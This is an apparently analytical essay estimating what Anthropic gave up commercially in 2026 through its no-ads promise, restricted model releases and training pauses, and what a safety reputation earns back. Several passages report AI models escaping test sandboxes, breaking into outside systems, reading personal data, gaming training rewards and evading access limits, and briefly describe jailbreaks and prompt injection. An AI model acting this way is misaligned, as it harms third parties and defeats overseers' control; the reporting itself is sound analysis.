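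About 13% of people who use Claude on Apple devices pay for it, according to Mint's *AI app market shift?* (2026). The table assumes that 87% of Claude users everywhere use it for free, and that each of them would earn Anthropic $2.80 a year. The last column compares the resulting revenue with Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

| Measure of Claude's audience | Users | Free users | Advertising revenue a year | Share of run rate |
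|---|---|---|---|---|
| App, second quarter of 2026 | 56 million | 49 million | $140 million | 0.2% |
| Website, August | 111 million | 97 million | $270 million | 0.3% |
| App and website (probably), May | 245 million | 213 million | $600 million | 0.7% |

These figures also assume that Claude's audience hasn't changed since the summer and that Anthropic could sell ads as well as OpenAI, which has been selling them for ten months. They are probably a little high because they apply revenue per weekly user to people who may open Claude only once a month.

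A Claude user's value to an advertiser is harder to estimate. ChatGPT shows ads when a question suggests that someone wants to buy something, which happened in about 26% of its responses in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. A request to fix a computer program rarely suggests that. But Claude's users are more likely to be professionals, whom sellers of business software would pay extra to reach. If a Claude user is worth half to twice as much as a ChatGPT user, the range widens to $70 million to $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1.5% of the run rate.

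In February 2026, Anthropic's executives had much less information. Claude had about 60 million monthly users in December 2025, by Sensor Tower's count. The best surviving evidence of expectations at that time is OpenAI's forecast, given to investors in April, that ads would bring in $2.5 billion in 2026. That is $2.50 per user across a billion users, a rate that would have brought in about $130 million for Claude, or 0.9% of Anthropic's run rate in mid-February. This estimate may be too high, since ChatGPT's ads were earning only $100 million a year two months after launch, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*.

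The promise could become far more expensive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI also forecast $100 billion a year from ads by the end of the decade. Claude's audience is between 6% and 22% of ChatGPT's, depending on the measure. If that held and the forecast came true, Anthropic would be giving up $6 billion to $22 billion a year. But OpenAI made the forecast to attract investors, and it looks set to fall far short of its forecast for 2026. Its ads reached a rate of $1 billion a year only at the end of August, so they are very unlikely to earn much more than $1 billion in 2026.

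### Why the promise may have paid for itself

Apart from the cost of a sales force and ad-placement software, nearly all the forgone revenue would have been profit, because refusing an advertiser frees no computing capacity to resell. The promise therefore costs Anthropic little on balance only if the forgone revenue is small or if staying free of ads brings in other money.

The advertising revenue Anthropic forgoes is small because its consumer audience is modest and it earns most of its money from businesses that pay by use. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) reports that the research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026 and 36.6% to use ChatGPT, a ratio of nearly seven to one. Among American subscribers, ChatGPT's lead is only about three to one, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026). So Claude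 trails ChatGPT by more among the free users whom ads would support than among paying subscribers.

A subscriber paying $20 a month also brings in as much as the ads shown to 86 free users. In May 2026, the average American user of Claude's mobile app, including those who paid nothing, spent $2.76 through it, about as much as OpenAI earns in a year from showing ads to a free ChatGPT user.

Workplace sales could matter even more. In its S-1, Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". The top of a sales funnel is the many people who try a product, a few of whom become valuable customers. The New Republic (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people who like Claude "seed adoption" at work, first in their own teams and later across whole organisations. Dropbox, Slack and Zoom had described their free versions to investors in similar terms.

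About 250 customers each paid Anthropic at least $10 million over the year to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). If ads in the free version had put off 27 customers of that size, the lost sales would have cancelled out the middle estimate of $270 million, before accounting for the cost of serving them. Business buyers care about impartial answers, which gives Anthropic another reason to avoid ads.

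Nobody has shown that ads would drive businesses away. OpenAI keeps ads out of its plans for businesses, and its total revenue rose by around 50% in the third quarter of 2026, months after it introduced ads. This evidence is inconclusive, because OpenAI might have grown faster without them.

Anthropic uses the promise to sell Claude. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists "monetization strategies that differ from those of certain competitors" as something that sets it apart, and the company claims there that business customers bring in more money than consumer AI. It also spends heavily to promote this message. Its marketing and advertising costs were $273 million higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, mainly because of product launches. That increase alone is about as large as the middle estimate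 of a year's forgone ad revenue.

Some analysts still expect Anthropic to change its mind. Netflix resisted advertising for years, then introduced it in 2022 after losing subscribers. Anthropic pays to serve free users who, according to its prospectus, "may never convert to paid plans", and it has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure. If free users stop upgrading, ads will look more attractive. The consultant Alex Tait disagrees, pointing out to Digiday that Anthropic is close to breaking even on its operations without ads.

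### What users think of ads

Ads don't seem to bother most people enough to make them stop using a chatbot. Forrester, a market research firm, asked 409 chatbot users in the United States, Britain and Canada what they would do if free versions carried ads. 83% said they would keep using them, and only 6% said they would start paying. But they objected to ads that blur the line between help and promotion, and to companies using or selling their personal data without permission.

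Forrester drew the sample from its own online panel and didn't weight it to match the population. It asked the questions from 6 to 9 February, when hardly anyone had seen an ad in ChatGPT, so respondents were guessing about future behaviour. But ChatGPT still had more than a billion weekly users at the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* had reported that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", though it didn't explain what those metrics were.

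This tolerance of ads weakens the theory that an ad-free chatbot would win over huge numbers of consumers, but Anthropic didn't need that many, because 1% of ChatGPT's audience is more than ten million people. Claude's American downloads rose from about 670,000 in January to 7.4 million in March, but the Pentagon dispute came in the middle of that period, so we can't tell how many people chose Claude because it had no ads.

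### Whether it has anything to do with safety

Anthropic argues against advertising on the grounds that a company that shows ads earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer. Its staff may then come to prefer versions of the model that keep people talking, possibly by flattering users or agreeing with them. This could harm someone with a delusion, who needs the model to disagree. The AI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February over the introduction of ads, warning that the company might optimise for engagement as social media companies have.

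A separate danger is that a model could learn to favour sponsors while seeming to give neutral advice. It would then be serving a hidden interest against its own user, which is a mild form of something AI safety researchers fear in more powerful systems. Anthropic also argued that developers don't yet understand how the goals they set for a model turn into particular behaviour, so training one to please advertisers could have unintended effects.

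That argument is weaker against ads of the kind OpenAI announced, which a separate system could place below a finished answer without training the model to sell anything. Even without ads, Anthropic has a motive to keep people talking, because it earns more when customers use Claude more, and subscribers who use it constantly are more likely to renew. Claude clearly held people's attention without ads. In September 2026, people who opened it spent an average of 27 minutes a day on it, compared with 23 for ChatGPT, according to Apptopia, another analytics firm, though long programming sessions may explain the difference.

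Another objection is that the promise is ordinary consumer protection or product positioning. People have worried about hidden sponsorship in newspapers and search results for decades without calling it AI safety. A model without ads could also help someone plan a cyberattack just as well as a model with them. The objection is mostly right. Manipulation by AI is a safety concern, and ads would add a motive for it, but the promise does not affect the catastrophic risks that Anthropic gives as its reason for existing.

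An opportunistic company would have had good reasons to promise not to show ads if it had Anthropic's customers, but not if it had OpenAI's billion users. OpenAI's different choice is therefore poor evidence about either company's principles. If we guess that 70 of 100 committed companies in Anthropic's position would have made the promise, and 55 of 100 opportunistic ones, a reader who was 50% confident that Anthropic is committed to safety should become 56% confident.

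## Restricted releases and paused training in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not offer the model to the public. When the company held back a model in 2022, hardly anyone knew, and it had no products to sell. By April 2026 it had hundreds of thousands of business customers who might have bought Mythos Preview. Anthropic also interrupted or delayed training several times in 2026.

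### What customers could still buy

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Anthropic restricted the model on the grounds that attackers could exploit such flaws before maintainers had fixed them. In one test, researchers asked an early version to break out of a sealed environment and message the safety researcher Sam Bowman. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

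The company gave those people early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generates. LLM Stats, a site that compares models, calculates that this was five times the price of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

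Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Providing $100 million of usage would have cost Anthropic about $15 million at its average margin for the first half of 2026. The true cost was higher if Mythos was more expensive to run than other models, or if paying customers were waiting for the same chips.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to everyone. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use. Approved security organisations could buy Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards removed.

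| Decision in 2026 | What Anthropic held back | For how long | What it still sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The model, from all but about 50 organisations at first | Nine weeks, until Fable 5; the version without safeguards stays restricted | Older models to everyone; Mythos to partners at $25/$125, later $10/$50 |
| Overhaul of training tasks, April | Changes to the tasks used in training | About a month | All released models |
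| Response to break-ins, summer | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks, longer for some training | All released models |
| New base model, date not public | The start of training | More than a month | All released models |

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October Amodei cited the Mythos decision as proof of Anthropic's caution and said the company had held the model back for four months. The public waited nine weeks from the announcement to Fable 5. He may have been counting from February, but Anthropic was still training the model for part of that month.

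Delaying the general release of Mythos could have been expensive. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $30 billion to $47 billion that spring, so it earned roughly $6.6 billion over the nine-week wait. If general release would have raised sales by 5% to 10%, the company gave up about $330 million to $660 million in revenue. But that assumes it had spare chips to serve the extra demand. If all its chips were already in use, Mythos would have displaced older models, and Anthropic gave up only the extra revenue Mythos would have earned per chip.

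Anthropic also used up some of its lead. In June it expected competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. That implies a lead of 8 to 14 months counting from April, so the two months to June were between a seventh and a quarter of it.

### The shutdown in June

US export controls imposed three days after Fable 5's release forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The lost sales are not evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue for safety, because it didn't choose to lose them.

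According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, Amodei had argued against a shutdown when officials phoned him. They were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, that Amazon had reported to them. Mowshowitz thought he was right, since the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to fix faulty code and older models could find the same faults. Amodei's resistance therefore doesn't show indifference to danger, but because he opposed the shutdown, it doesn't count as a sacrifice by Anthropic either.

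*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay in the newsletter itbb, points out that outsiders can easily confuse the two kinds of interruption. In a pause that it controlled itself, a company would stop building or releasing its next model, whereas the government withdrew a model that was already on sale.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, though nobody had ordered it to. According to LLM Stats, the decision also didn't follow from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which voluntarily ties the safeguards a model needs to what it can do. So Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its own rules.

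### Whether Anthropic had enough chips

Anthropic may not have been able to serve Mythos to everyone anyway. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably shaped the decision. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from running Claude through outside programs such as OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said then that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". According to MediaPost, a draft announcement leaked before the launch described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

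Fable 5's launch also suggests that Anthropic was short of capacity. The company included the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until capacity increased.

A company that is merely short of chips can raise its price until demand falls to what it can supply. Anthropic instead chose its customers by the software they maintained. It then put Fable 5 on general sale while still short of capacity, and charged the same for it as for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. A shortage therefore can't explain why only approved customers could buy Mythos 5. In November the newest version, Mythos 5.2, was still limited to vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

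The shortage probably reduced what the nine-week wait cost Anthropic, and it may have made the wait longer. It doesn't explain the restriction on hacking, which continued after the wait ended. Anthropic loses little revenue from the requests that restriction blocks, though, because Opus answers them and security firms can apply for the full version.

Its side effects may have cost more. Customers complained that Fable refused harmless requests, and many businesses disliked a new rule that Anthropic would keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the company's troubles in the third quarter. By September Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards and had introduced a way to monitor business customers without storing their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had said at the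 launch that it would reduce false alarms, and a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests isn't necessarily weaker against harmful ones, so these changes may not be a retreat under commercial pressure.

### Publicity and lawsuits

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can also advertise its power. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it initially released only a weaker version of GPT-2 because the full model might be used to spread misinformation. The fear proved exaggerated. In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) was still unsure whether that had been a marketing gimmick. He took Mythos more seriously because he thought a company leaving "a ton of money on the table" must have a good reason, though publicity could itself be that reason.

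Khlaaf, the critic who accused Anthropic of a "veneer of safety", objected that it hadn't compared Mythos with the tools programmers already use to find flaws, and hadn't said how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. Those objections are fair, and Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger. But the danger was probably real, because Anthropic gave the model to Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose engineers could check whether it worked, and at least one of the flaws Anthropic publicised, in the operating system OpenBSD, has since been patched.

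A real danger doesn't rule out a selfish motive, however, because a selfish company would also fear the consequences. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that it could be sued over harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that selling Mythos to everyone without safeguards would have earned an extra $500 million but carried a 1% chance of a cyberattack that cost Anthropic $100 billion. The expected loss would be $1 billion, so a selfish company would hold the model back too. Anthropic did have $100 billion to lose, since investors had valued it at $380 billion in February.

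Waiting longer than self-interest required would have better distinguished a company committed to safety from an opportunist, but Anthropic didn't clearly do so. It wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could". It released the model even though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress in a short trial towards a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Other testers had found no universal jailbreak. Releasing a well-protected model at that point was defensible, but an opportunist worried about lawsuits could have released it on the same day.

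### Pausing after the break-ins

In July Anthropic found that its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left the internet connected. The Indian Express reports that four models gained access to outside systems in sessions lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, and that one obtained administrator rights and read someone's personal information. On 4 August the UK institute disclosed a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5.

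Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The pause lasted several weeks and covered the higher-risk practice tasks, which Anthropic calls environments. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the tests and most of the training had resumed with new monitoring by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for review.

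Customers could still buy every released model during the pause. The pause may even have helped sales for a while, since Anthropic uses the same pool of chips to train models and serve customers. Anthropic would lose revenue later if the pause made its next model late or worse. It didn't disclose how much of its training it had paused, so outsiders have no basis for estimating that loss.

Anthropic was mostly fixing a problem it had missed. It admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Almost any company would suspend a test that had just led to a break-in on a stranger's computer, if only to avoid being sued over another one.

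Anthropic's actions in the spring are more interesting because they came before the break-ins. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and halted most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the reassignments alongside the summer pauses, but by Anthropic's account most of those teams had finished by early summer.

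Anthropic later tested the effects of such faulty tasks by training a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that seemed likely to earn a good score. The company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. If the result is right, cleaning up the tasks was valuable safety work.

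The effort also made business sense. A model that learns to cheat on its practice tasks will write code that passes the tests but doesn't work, and programmers are Anthropic's most important customers. Better security protects the company's property as well as the public. Still, halting new features for weeks, in a quarter when revenue more than doubled, must have cost something, and Anthropic got no praise for it at the time. It didn't describe the effort publicly until 31 August, when it had to explain break-ins.

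### The training run that started late

Anthropic also disclosed in the October S-1 that it had delayed pre-training of a new model, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* explains that the company held off for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft of the model's weights, though some headlines called the delay a halt. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards.

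That is a serious safety concern, but any business would also have a commercial reason to improve its security before making its most valuable product. Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $5.6 billion a month. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost about $560 million, more than the highest estimate of what the ban on Chinese-controlled customers costs in a year. The delay would cost much less if Anthropic made up the lost time before release.

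Publicity is a weak explanation for this delay. Anthropic didn't mention it in its long August account of its safety work, though the delay may not have happened by then. It disclosed the delay in a list of risks to investors, where inventing it could have led to a lawsuit. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that the delay happened and that security was the reason. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its property.

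### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI faced similar choices that summer and made similar decisions. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote in a September post, "Path to Astra", that it had restarted that run on 28 August. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Like Anthropic, it gave no dollar figure.

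In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability under its safety policy. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities, which is nearly the same arrangement as Fable and Mythos.

Later that month, one of OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

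OpenAI's September pause was broader than any that Anthropic has described, though its July break-in was also larger. Shelving GPT-6.1 may have been the bigger commercial sacrifice, since Anthropic still sold Mythos to its partners and OpenAI was behind its revenue targets that autumn. But customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits, so OpenAI may have just declined to sell a faulty product. By late October Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2.

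Few people think of OpenAI as the more cautious company. If it made the same choices under the same risks, those choices don't show that Anthropic was more committed to safety. Both companies may have been sincere, but both were also recovering from break-ins and reportedly preparing to sell shares, and Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look more attentive to safety.

Anthropic deserves more credit for restricting Mythos than for the summer pauses. It restricted Mythos five months before OpenAI restricted Astra, and before Anthropic's own break-ins came to light. If we guess that 85 of 100 companies committed to safety and 60 of 100 opportunistic ones would have done the same, a reader who was 50% confident that Anthropic is committed to safety should become 59% confident. For the summer pauses, 95 and 85 seem like better guesses, and they raise confidence from 50% to only 53%.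 By the same guesses, not pausing would have lowered it from 50% to 25%, so even an opportunistic company had a strong reason to pause.

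## What a reputation for safety earns from customers and researchers

A reputation for safety can earn back some of the money a company gave up to get it. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers cost the company perhaps 1% to 2% of its run rate at the time, if it resold most of the freed capacity, so a 2% rise in sales would have made up the loss.

Most of Anthropic's reputation for safety comes from sources other than its decisions to forgo revenue. It publishes a lot of safety research, and before it had turned anyone away, people in the industry already knew that its founders had left OpenAI over safety. An estimate of what a decision cost Anthropic should therefore subtract only the value of whatever reputation that decision added.

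### What Anthropic tells investors and customers

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that failing to manage AI safety risks could harm its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Securities filings are meant to inform investors about risks to their investment, so the imbalance is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. The warning matters more, because the harm it describes gives even a selfish Anthropic a reason to spend money on safety, up to the value of the damage it expects to prevent.

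A stand on principle can also hurt a company's reputation. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the Pentagon dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule. Consumers may consider the company principled, but the same dispute may worry defence contractors who don't want a supplier that quarrels with the government.

Amodei has made a stronger claim. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that he told Fortune in 2025 that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its goal of building safe AI, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but part of the claim is plausible. A bank that lets Claude answer its customers needs it to follow the bank's instructions rather than improvise.

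Apple is an encouraging precedent for him. In 2016 it refused to help investigators get into a dead gunman's iPhone, and Donald Trump, then running for president, attacked it. Apple later made privacy part of its brand, partly to set itself apart from Google (Eadicicco and Goldman, 2026, *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*). But Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, while Google depends on advertising that uses personal data. Apple could therefore afford to promote privacy more easily than Google could, much as Anthropic can more easily afford than its rivals to make freedom from advertising part of its brand.

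### What buyers mean by safety

Businesses that ask for a safe model usually want one that is reliable, keeps their data private and resists manipulation. The best-known form of manipulation is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it advertised the model as harder to trick this way than any other leading model. Preventing a catastrophe is a different kind of safety, which includes stopping a customer from designing a biological weapon and keeping the model from acting against its makers.

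The same research sometimes serves both purposes, since a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. But the two can conflict, as they did over the 30-day data retention that came with Fable 5. Anthropic argued that sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request separately and deleting it immediately would miss the pattern.

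Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that banks and other regulated firms understood the argument but still couldn't buy, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive data. Anthropic was losing sales because a measure meant to prevent catastrophe made Claude less safe by these buyers' standards.

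In September, Anthropic changed the arrangement so that customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems still look for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reads them. Eight members of a financial-security group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs and Citi had spent months working out what a large bank would need. The group's president said they wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look.

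The new system should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch him. It would work less well if the customer itself misused Claude, though a large bank is unlikely to build a bioweapon. Anthropic deserves some credit for accepting the lost sales for about three months, and the new arrangement may preserve most of the protection. Still, customers pushed Anthropic to protect their own privacy and had no comparable reason to push it to protect strangers.

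### What surveys of buyers can tell us

Venture capital firms that invest in AI companies ran several of the best-known surveys of why businesses choose a model. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed 600 technology decision-makers at American companies for *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*. Among companies that had switched models, 46% named security and safety as a reason, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% additional capabilities.

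That supports Amodei less than it appears to, and it suits an investor in Anthropic. Respondents could pick several reasons, and the gaps between the answers are too small to rank them. The survey also combined security and safety in one answer, which people worried about leaked customer records would have chosen along with people worried about human extinction. Corporate technology departments probably have far more of the former.

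Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, a smaller survey of about 150 technical leaders, concluded that buyers mostly seek the best-performing model. It put Anthropic's share of business use at 32%, ahead of OpenAI's 25%. Anthropic's lead was larger for writing code, where its 42% share was twice OpenAI's. Only 11% of respondents had switched suppliers in the previous year.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had the opposite interest as an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives at large companies for a report in early 2026. It also found Anthropic gaining ground, and the executives who favoured Claude for software and data analysis credited its fast-improving capabilities. Bias is a less likely explanation because investors with opposing interests reached similar conclusions about performance.

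A 2% gain in sales would have made up for the revenue lost to the Chinese ban, but none of these surveys could detect a gain that small. A survey of 600 people has a margin of error of about four percentage points. None of the surveys included a question about whether buyers had heard of Anthropic's refusals or thought better of the company for them.

### The case that customers are buying code

Sales patterns show more clearly what customers value. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes Claude Code's success in large companies to its ability to reason through many steps of software development. Some companies have since cut back on Claude Code because it costs too much, so price still mattered to them despite Anthropic's reputation for safety.

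The largest customers fit the same explanation. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that the two largest are now widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX owns the programming tool Cursor, and Microsoft owns GitHub, whose coding assistant offers Claude. Companies like these compete to serve programmers who can see within minutes whether a model's code works.

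Anthropic built Claude Code for its own staff and began selling it as an afterthought, according to Mint's 2025 profile *The dark horse of AI labs*. The company now hopes that programmers, who tend to adopt new technology early, will help it reach the rest of their firms.

Mowshowitz may be right to blame the quality of Anthropic's models for the slower third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic disclosed the models' break-ins in the same quarter, so we can't tell from the revenue figures whether customers were responding to quality or to safety.

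Safety and coding performance also overlap more than people in this debate suggest. A model that deletes the wrong files or fakes a passing test is both unsafe and bad at programming. Work on making models honest probably helps Anthropic sell coding tools, even if no customer asks for honesty by name.

A reputation for safety probably helps Claude get onto most businesses' shortlists, and they then choose based on performance. Some people, though, chose Claude because of the Pentagon dispute. Even a small effect could be worth a lot now. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so 1% more would be about $680 million a year. That is more than the claimed cost of the Chinese ban, but at the time of the ban 1% was only about $50 million. Critics who subtract today's gains from the cost of a 2025 decision are therefore mistaken, as are defenders who add today's losses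 to it.

### Who stays at each company

Researchers are more likely than customers to reward a reputation for safety, because many of them care about catastrophic risk and can judge a company's work on it. The data on where they go come mainly from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public information such as online profiles. Its May 2025 figures, reported in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023.

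| Company | Still there two years later |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean anything. If Anthropic hired 150 people in that period, three more departures would have erased the lead. DeepMind has also used contracts that stop some of its British staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, which makes leaving harder. The low figure for Meta may partly reflect layoffs rather than voluntary departures, since the company cut roughly 21,000 jobs in late 2022 and 2023.

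SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. If these ratios compare the number of people moving, some of the imbalance comes from the companies' different sizes. A company with three times as many engineers would lose three times as many to its smaller competitor as it gained, even if staff at both were equally likely to switch. SignalFire's researchers also described Anthropic as "the hot new startup", which attracts people whatever its views on safety.

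Public profiles can also be out of date. Two Anthropic engineers had reportedly joined Meta by the summer of 2025, and neither had changed his profile.

The value of Anthropic's better retention can be roughly estimated. By Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. If it lost them at OpenAI's rate instead of its own, about 690 more would leave over two years. If replacing each one costs $500,000 in recruiting and lost work, keeping them saves about $170 million a year. If a third of the difference in retention came from Anthropic's reputation for safety, that reputation would save about $57 million a year in retention alone. This is close to the profit Anthropic lost from the Chinese ban if it resold most of the capacity. The one-third share and the replacement cost are both guesses, but the saving would not be trivial under any plausible values.

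### Mission, pay and rising shares

Anthropic's staff have had a strong financial reason to stay. Investors valued the company at about $4 billion in spring 2023 and $61 billion two years later. Someone who joined in early 2023 and left before earning all their shares would have given up shares worth about 15 times their original value, ignoring dilution from new shares. OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold over roughly the same period, so its staff had a similar incentive to stay, but they left more often.

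Rising share values don't fully explain why people stay at an AI lab. DeepMind's staff receive shares in Google's parent company, which rose much more slowly than Anthropic's, yet nearly as many of them stayed. DeepMind's retention also weakens the case that Anthropic's mission keeps its staff, since Google has dropped promises on weapons that Anthropic's admirers care about. People also stay because they like their colleagues or have the best computers to work with.

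Refusing a larger offer should be better evidence of belief in a company's mission than simply staying there. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered some AI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that several of his employees turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission. He also refused to match such offers, saying this would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues.

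If the mission let Anthropic keep people without matching Meta's pay, it saved the company a lot of money. But Sam Altman claimed that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers either. Staying at Anthropic also turned out to be lucrative. An employee with $10 million of shares at the $61 billion valuation would have held about $330 million at the $2 trillion valuation Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, again ignoring dilution. Nobody could count on that in 2025, but Anthropic was already negotiating a valuation far above $61 billion that summer, so refusing Meta was less of a sacrifice than it looked.

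Some researchers have joined Anthropic for the sake of safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers drawn by a reputation for safety don't always stay, however. Schulman left Anthropic about six months later.

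Leike and Schulman are famous and explained publicly why they joined, but there is no good survey of why the thousands of other employees did. TechRepublic suggests that younger researchers often choose based on mission when several companies offer similar pay. This is plausible, but it would make the mission a tie-breaker.

Anthropic tries to find out in interviews whether candidates would put safety ahead of money. According to an Axios report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety's sake and its stock fell to zero. The question is a good one, but the answer is weak evidence, because a candidate who wants the money can say he would be content, and he will have heard about the question beforehand.

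Amodei has worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. He and the six other founders each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares when the company went public, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At the final price of $83, each founder would receive about $280 million. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't binding.

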